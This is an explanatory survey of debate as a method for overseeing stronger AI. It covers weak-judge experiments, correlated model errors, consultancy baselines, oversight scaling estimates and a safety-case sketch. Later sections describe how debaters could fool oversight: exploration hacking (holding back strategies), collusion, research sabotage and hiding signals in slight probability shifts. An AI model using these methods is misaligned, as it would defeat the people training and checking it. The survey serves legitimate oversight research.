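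The university students who judged debates about QuALITY stories come closest to this. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says they worked several hours a week for several months and still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Such errors would matter if the verdicts were used to train a model, because in the setting Lechner and colleagues studied, the model's error rate may never fall as low as the judge's. Bowman worries that people may have blind spots that no amount of feedback can remove, and he calls it a big open question whether training on familiar subjects would carry over to much harder ones.

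An AI judge could get far more practice than a person. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and checking its predictions by showing the same debates to people. They thought this judge could be less capable than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating. But a model that predicts human verdicts perfectly also reproduces human mistakes, and correcting those mistakes again requires true answers. A model without this training may not be a good substitute for a person either, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but often didn't help weaker models.

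Training a model judge may also fail to protect the people who rely on it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier on school mathematics problems with known answers. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that did. In each round, the verifier trained on a mix of solutions from earlier rounds, and then the provers trained against the new verifier.

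The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at recognising the helpful prover's solutions as correct. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. Unlike the verifier, they had not been able to adapt as the errors became subtler.

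## What can an experiment with a weak judge show about overseeing stronger AI?

Researchers can't test debate directly on questions that no person can answer, because they couldn't tell whether the verdicts were right. Instead, they have a judge who knows less than an expert supervise an AI system through debate, and then they check whether the verdicts reach the expert's standard. Julian Michael calls this "sandwiching" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

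Extending the results to AI systems that surpass the experts depends on several substitutions:

- Hidden evidence stands in for superior reasoning.
- A small model often stands in for a human judge.
- Debaters defend assigned answers, although the 2018 proposal lets both choose the truth.
- A comparison protocol stands in for what developers would do without debate.
- Questions with known answers stand in for questions without them.

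### Missing evidence and missing reasoning

A judge who lacks evidence needs the right fact. In a card game, for example, turning over one card may show who is winning. A judge who reasons poorly needs steps it can follow. A chess spectator can see every piece, but one who can't tell who is winning needs to see a line of moves short enough to follow.

Experiments with these two kinds of judge therefore test different parts of debate. When Khan and colleagues hid the text, their model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding the arguments made it less accurate. When the judge sees the whole problem, debaters can offer only arguments, the part that helped least when the text was hidden. Success with hidden texts is good evidence that competition brings out relevant facts, but weak evidence that it brings out explanations a judge can follow.

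Jiang and colleagues argue that adversarial persuasion requires a capable judge, and that a weak judge needs disagreements reduced to simple points it can check. The theoretical protocols do this by narrowing a dispute until one small claim is left, but Buhl and colleagues point out that experiments have mainly used simple debates with little of this narrowing. A disappointing result from three rounds of free argument is therefore weak evidence about how well the theoretical protocols would work.

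### A model in place of a person

Model judges are popular partly because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models and 507 from people. Both groups judged the same debates, so the study directly tests whether models can replace human judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by about 6 points after debates and 8 after consultancies, whereas people improved only after debates. If Claude had been the only judge, debate and consultancy would have looked about equally harmful. When the researchers gave Claude a false belief, its accuracy fell after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancies, the reverse of the human pattern.

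Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are especially strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

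Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

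Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, by reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. Using models from different families lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and raised it slightly when the researchers read the activations another way. A judge from a different developer may therefore be only slightly more likely to notice an error that both debaters share.

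Shared errors could make debate look worse than it would with a human judge, who might notice a mistake that all the models miss. But debate could look better if the judge favours similar models. The judge may accept the claims of a similar consultant too readily, whereas in a debate between two copies of one model, any favouritism should roughly cancel out.

Human judges have weaknesses of their own. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, the four rhetorical techniques had estimated effects on participants of 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, although none was statistically significant alone. The researchers showed participants only rewrites that had swayed at least one model, so the result suggests that model judges may help to predict human weaknesses. For the same reason, the experiment can't show which human weaknesses the models lack.

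In some plans, a model is the intended judge rather than a stand-in for a person. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to train each generation of AI on verdicts from the previous one, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol. Experiments with small model judges test this plan fairly directly, but they don't test whether human auditors would notice what the judge missed.

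### Assigned sides

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noted that debate theory predicts accurate supervision only after debaters have been trained to convergence on the weak judge's signal. Their debaters had no such training, and in two of their four consultancy and debate protocols, the researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for. Lechner and colleagues make a related point about the theorems, which is that proving a debate can certify an answer doesn't show that a model can learn to produce it.

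Assigning answers also means that the dishonest debater lies only because it was instructed to. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. A debater that lies on instruction may be less skilled at it than one that has learned through training that lying wins debates. If so, the experiments overstate the honest side's advantage.

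Assigning answers also makes half of the claims false, which would be unusual in practice. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, however common wrong answers are. But if 90 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so fewer than a third of its rejections are justified. In training, the judge would still favour correct answers, but someone using its verdicts to find errors would get many false alarms.

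Both answers in a debate can also be wrong, a case the usual experiments exclude. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that researchers have barely explored how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction.

### Which baseline is fair?

Researchers have compared debate with four main alternatives, and beating each one shows something different.

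| Baseline | What the judge or developer gets | What it shows if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random evidence | Evidence that nobody selected | Selecting evidence helps, even when a liar selects half of it |
| Consultant with an assigned answer | One adviser, wrong half the time | An opponent helps against an adviser who often lies |
| Consultant free to choose | One adviser defending the answer it expects to be most convincing | An opponent adds something to training on the judge's approval |
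| Average of many judgements | Several verdicts, or one judge's verdicts on many samples of evidence | Debate does more than cancel out random errors |

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy has the same structure as a common situation outside experiments, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But consultancy's poor results come from experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so debate's lead in those experiments probably overstates how much an opponent would add in ordinary use.

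In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that a consultant free to choose which answer to argue for could even do better than debate. Suppose the judge reads only Spanish and one text in 20 is in Spanish. In a debate with assigned answers, the honest side can convince the judge only when the text is in Spanish. The judge guesses on the other texts and is right 52.5% of the time overall. A consultant that knows the right answer but not which languages the judge reads does best by always telling the truth, in case the judge can check it, so all its answers are correct.

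This example compares two different measures, the judge's accuracy in debate and the accuracy of the consultant's answers. A commenter who had worked on debate experiments replied that debaters could also choose their answers, and that trained debaters should then learn to tell the truth for the same reason. Roger agreed. The fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and a debate in which the debaters choose their answers.

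The commenter also defended assigned answers for a narrower purpose, measuring how much useful information each protocol provides. This is easier when both protocols start at 50%, because a judge gains nothing by just trusting the adviser. That seems reasonable for studying how debate works, but it doesn't show that developers should use debate instead of simpler training.

Another commenter objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. For example, a consultant could give a non-expert plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational. A non-expert who saw both cases together might be able to spot the false one. But if the false case is more convincing on its own, a consultant who can choose which side to argue will defend it every time. Roger accepted that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AI,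 but thought it was unclear when this would start to matter.

The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is close to the comparison Roger wanted, because the baseline model chose its own solutions. Debate still did better than the baseline in this stricter test on competition mathematics.

An average of many judgements is another demanding baseline when errors are random. In the image study with a frozen judge, it did nearly as well as debate. But shared errors limit it. According to a formula in *SLMJury*, K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

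K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. The formula gives the same result for a correlation of about 0.44. Debate could help with these shared errors, but only if a debater notices them and can convince the judge.

### Questions without known answers

Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics because they could check the answers. They want to use debate for tasks whose quality is harder to measure, such as open-ended research, good writing, or code that is easy to maintain as well as correct. They suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with smaller models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as the correct answers.

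This test can fail when the models are similar. If the more powerful judge makes the same mistake as the debaters, the researchers will count a wrong answer as right. Gorbett and colleagues found that as many as 37% of the claims that two models accepted in writing were false.

Some errors that models share can be detected even when nobody knows the answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions reveal 6 of the 10 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent but wrong.

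Researchers could apply the same check to debate verdicts by holding separate debates about a claim and its opposite. Contradictory verdicts would give a minimum for the judge's error rate, but the check would miss cases where a liar persuades the judge of the same false account both times.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to predict what happens as the overseen system becomes stronger. The researchers measured general capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. If one model were rated 400 points above another, people would prefer its answer about ten times in 11. The researchers also rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in four games, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general capability.

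They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together about 52% of the time. At a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game, the estimates were:

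| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is less than 2 points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, and it gets closer to 50% as the gap grows. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but random play almost never succeeds in the other three.

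The estimate extrapolates from models with general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no pair in the study was more than 274 points apart. It assumes that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. If judges stop improving, or if debaters become much better at exploiting them, the estimate will be too high. It also assumes that the debaters oppose each other and that success at one step doesn't depend on success at another.

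The data behind the lines are limited too. Each set contained only 20 questions, and on one set neither the judges' nor the debaters' performance changed much with capability. The debaters were instructed to argue for assigned answers but had not been trained to win debates. The 51.7% is therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast, but it does show that debate's advantage might almost disappear at a gap not much larger than those the researchers tested.

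### From winning debates to honest behaviour

Even an excellent judge would be only one part of an argument that a trained system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues sketch the whole argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as producing false results. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
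2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Most experiments with weak judges test whether the judge recognises correct answers, which is part of claim 2. Training experiments also provide some evidence for claim 1. The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, so claim 2 holds only if people make few systematic errors and the model imitates them faithfully. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model might deliberately misrepresent human views, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

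A serious threat to claim 1 is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose a critic knows a good objection to a particular kind of lie. If it uses the objection in 1% of 1,000 relevant debates, training has about ten chances to reward it. But if the critic never uses the objection, training can't reward it, and the reward curve may level off as if the game had reached equilibrium.

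Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible checks. For example, a developer could stop updating the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward then falls sharply, the proposer may have been holding back better strategies. But the check works only if the critic tries to win, and a critic that is a copy of the proposer might also hold back. The researchers say nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration.

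Whether debaters collude also depends on exploration. Because the game is zero-sum, a critic gets more reward for exposing a lie than for staying quiet, so training should break up an agreement to lie. But this happens only if the critic sometimes breaks the agreement and training can reinforce that behaviour. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that debate training can prevent collusion if it starts with models that are not already trying to collude, but that models that are already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. Tests in which researchers instruct two models to disagree provide little evidence about that danger.

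For claim 3, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training while the system is in use. A system that behaved well only during training could then never safely stop behaving well, since every answer could affect its later rewards. For claim 4, they propose keeping the research agent in an offline data centre and resetting it after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% are bad, that is about ten bad actions. This is acceptable only if serious sabotage would take many more than ten, and if the agent can't continue a plan after a reset.

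The argument would not work where one mistake could be disastrous. Even for low-stakes research, Buhl and colleagues call it "not strong with current techniques". An experiment in which the judge was very accurate would strengthen one part of the argument but leave exploration and collusion largely untested.

### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater can tell the truth and still pursue a goal of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and an honest debater could prove it in several ways, but it chooses evidence that also suggests someone neglected the maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement may be true, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame, which the debate was not supposed to settle.

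The opponent may have no reason to object, because pointing out this choice wouldn't help it to prove that the bridge is safe. Holland and colleagues describe the debater as maximising

Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is how much the hidden aim matters to the debater. Many arguments may give nearly the same Φ, which leaves the debater free to choose the one with the highest Ψ.

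They analyse this for doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation. That debater can signal a hidden yes-or-no answer by shifting every probability slightly up or down. When the protocol's sensitivity K is 1, shifts below 1 in 2,400 have almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. The information the transcript contains about the hidden answer grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift. Ignoring constants, a shift close to that limit would take about 6 million steps to reveal most of the answer.

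Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a pattern of small shifts over many steps. Checking 100 steps together would detect shifts about ten times smaller, but it would give the judge more work. The method also covers only this kind of signal, and nobody has a similar numerical test for slanted choices of evidence in ordinary language.

How serious this problem is depends on what happens to the transcript. If a developer discards it after training and keeps only the first answer, a hidden message in a later turn may reach nobody except the judge. But the first answer can also be selective about what it includes. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar risk in research papers that mislead subtly without making false claims, which debates about whether claims are true might not catch.

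Honesty may also be too narrow a goal. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects the argument that a truthful AI system would solve alignment by letting people ask it what to do. An outside judge can check whether an answer follows a user's instructions, but may not know what the user meant. The user may also be mistaken about what they want. Michael proposes experiments in which an AI system helps people clarify their goals, but the experiments would need a way to distinguish clarification from manipulation.

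### What small experiments can do

Small, inexpensive experiments can still show that a rule is bad. The image study showed this for the early-rival rule, and the 2026 training experiment showed it for critiques without a word limit. A developer who wanted to use either rule with stronger models would need a good reason to expect a different result.

A failed experiment doesn't always mean the protocol is flawed. Debate didn't help in the first hidden-text experiments but did in later ones, and Guan and Hou's models may have been too weak for prover-estimator debate. A failure is more informative when the players are clearly capable of the task and researchers can identify which of the protocol's rules caused it.

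Simple games also make it easier to find out why a protocol works. In the image experiment, researchers could calculate the best moves exactly and vary each player's strength, so they could trace much of debate's advantage over consultancy to the way an opponent limits the search. A large experiment with language models might have found the same advantage without showing its cause.

The image researchers also recommend checking, before comparing consultancy with debate, whether a consultant gets more reward for deceiving the judge than for answering honestly. If honest answers already get the highest reward, no opponent is needed to make honesty the best strategy, and the comparison mostly measures which protocol is easier to train.
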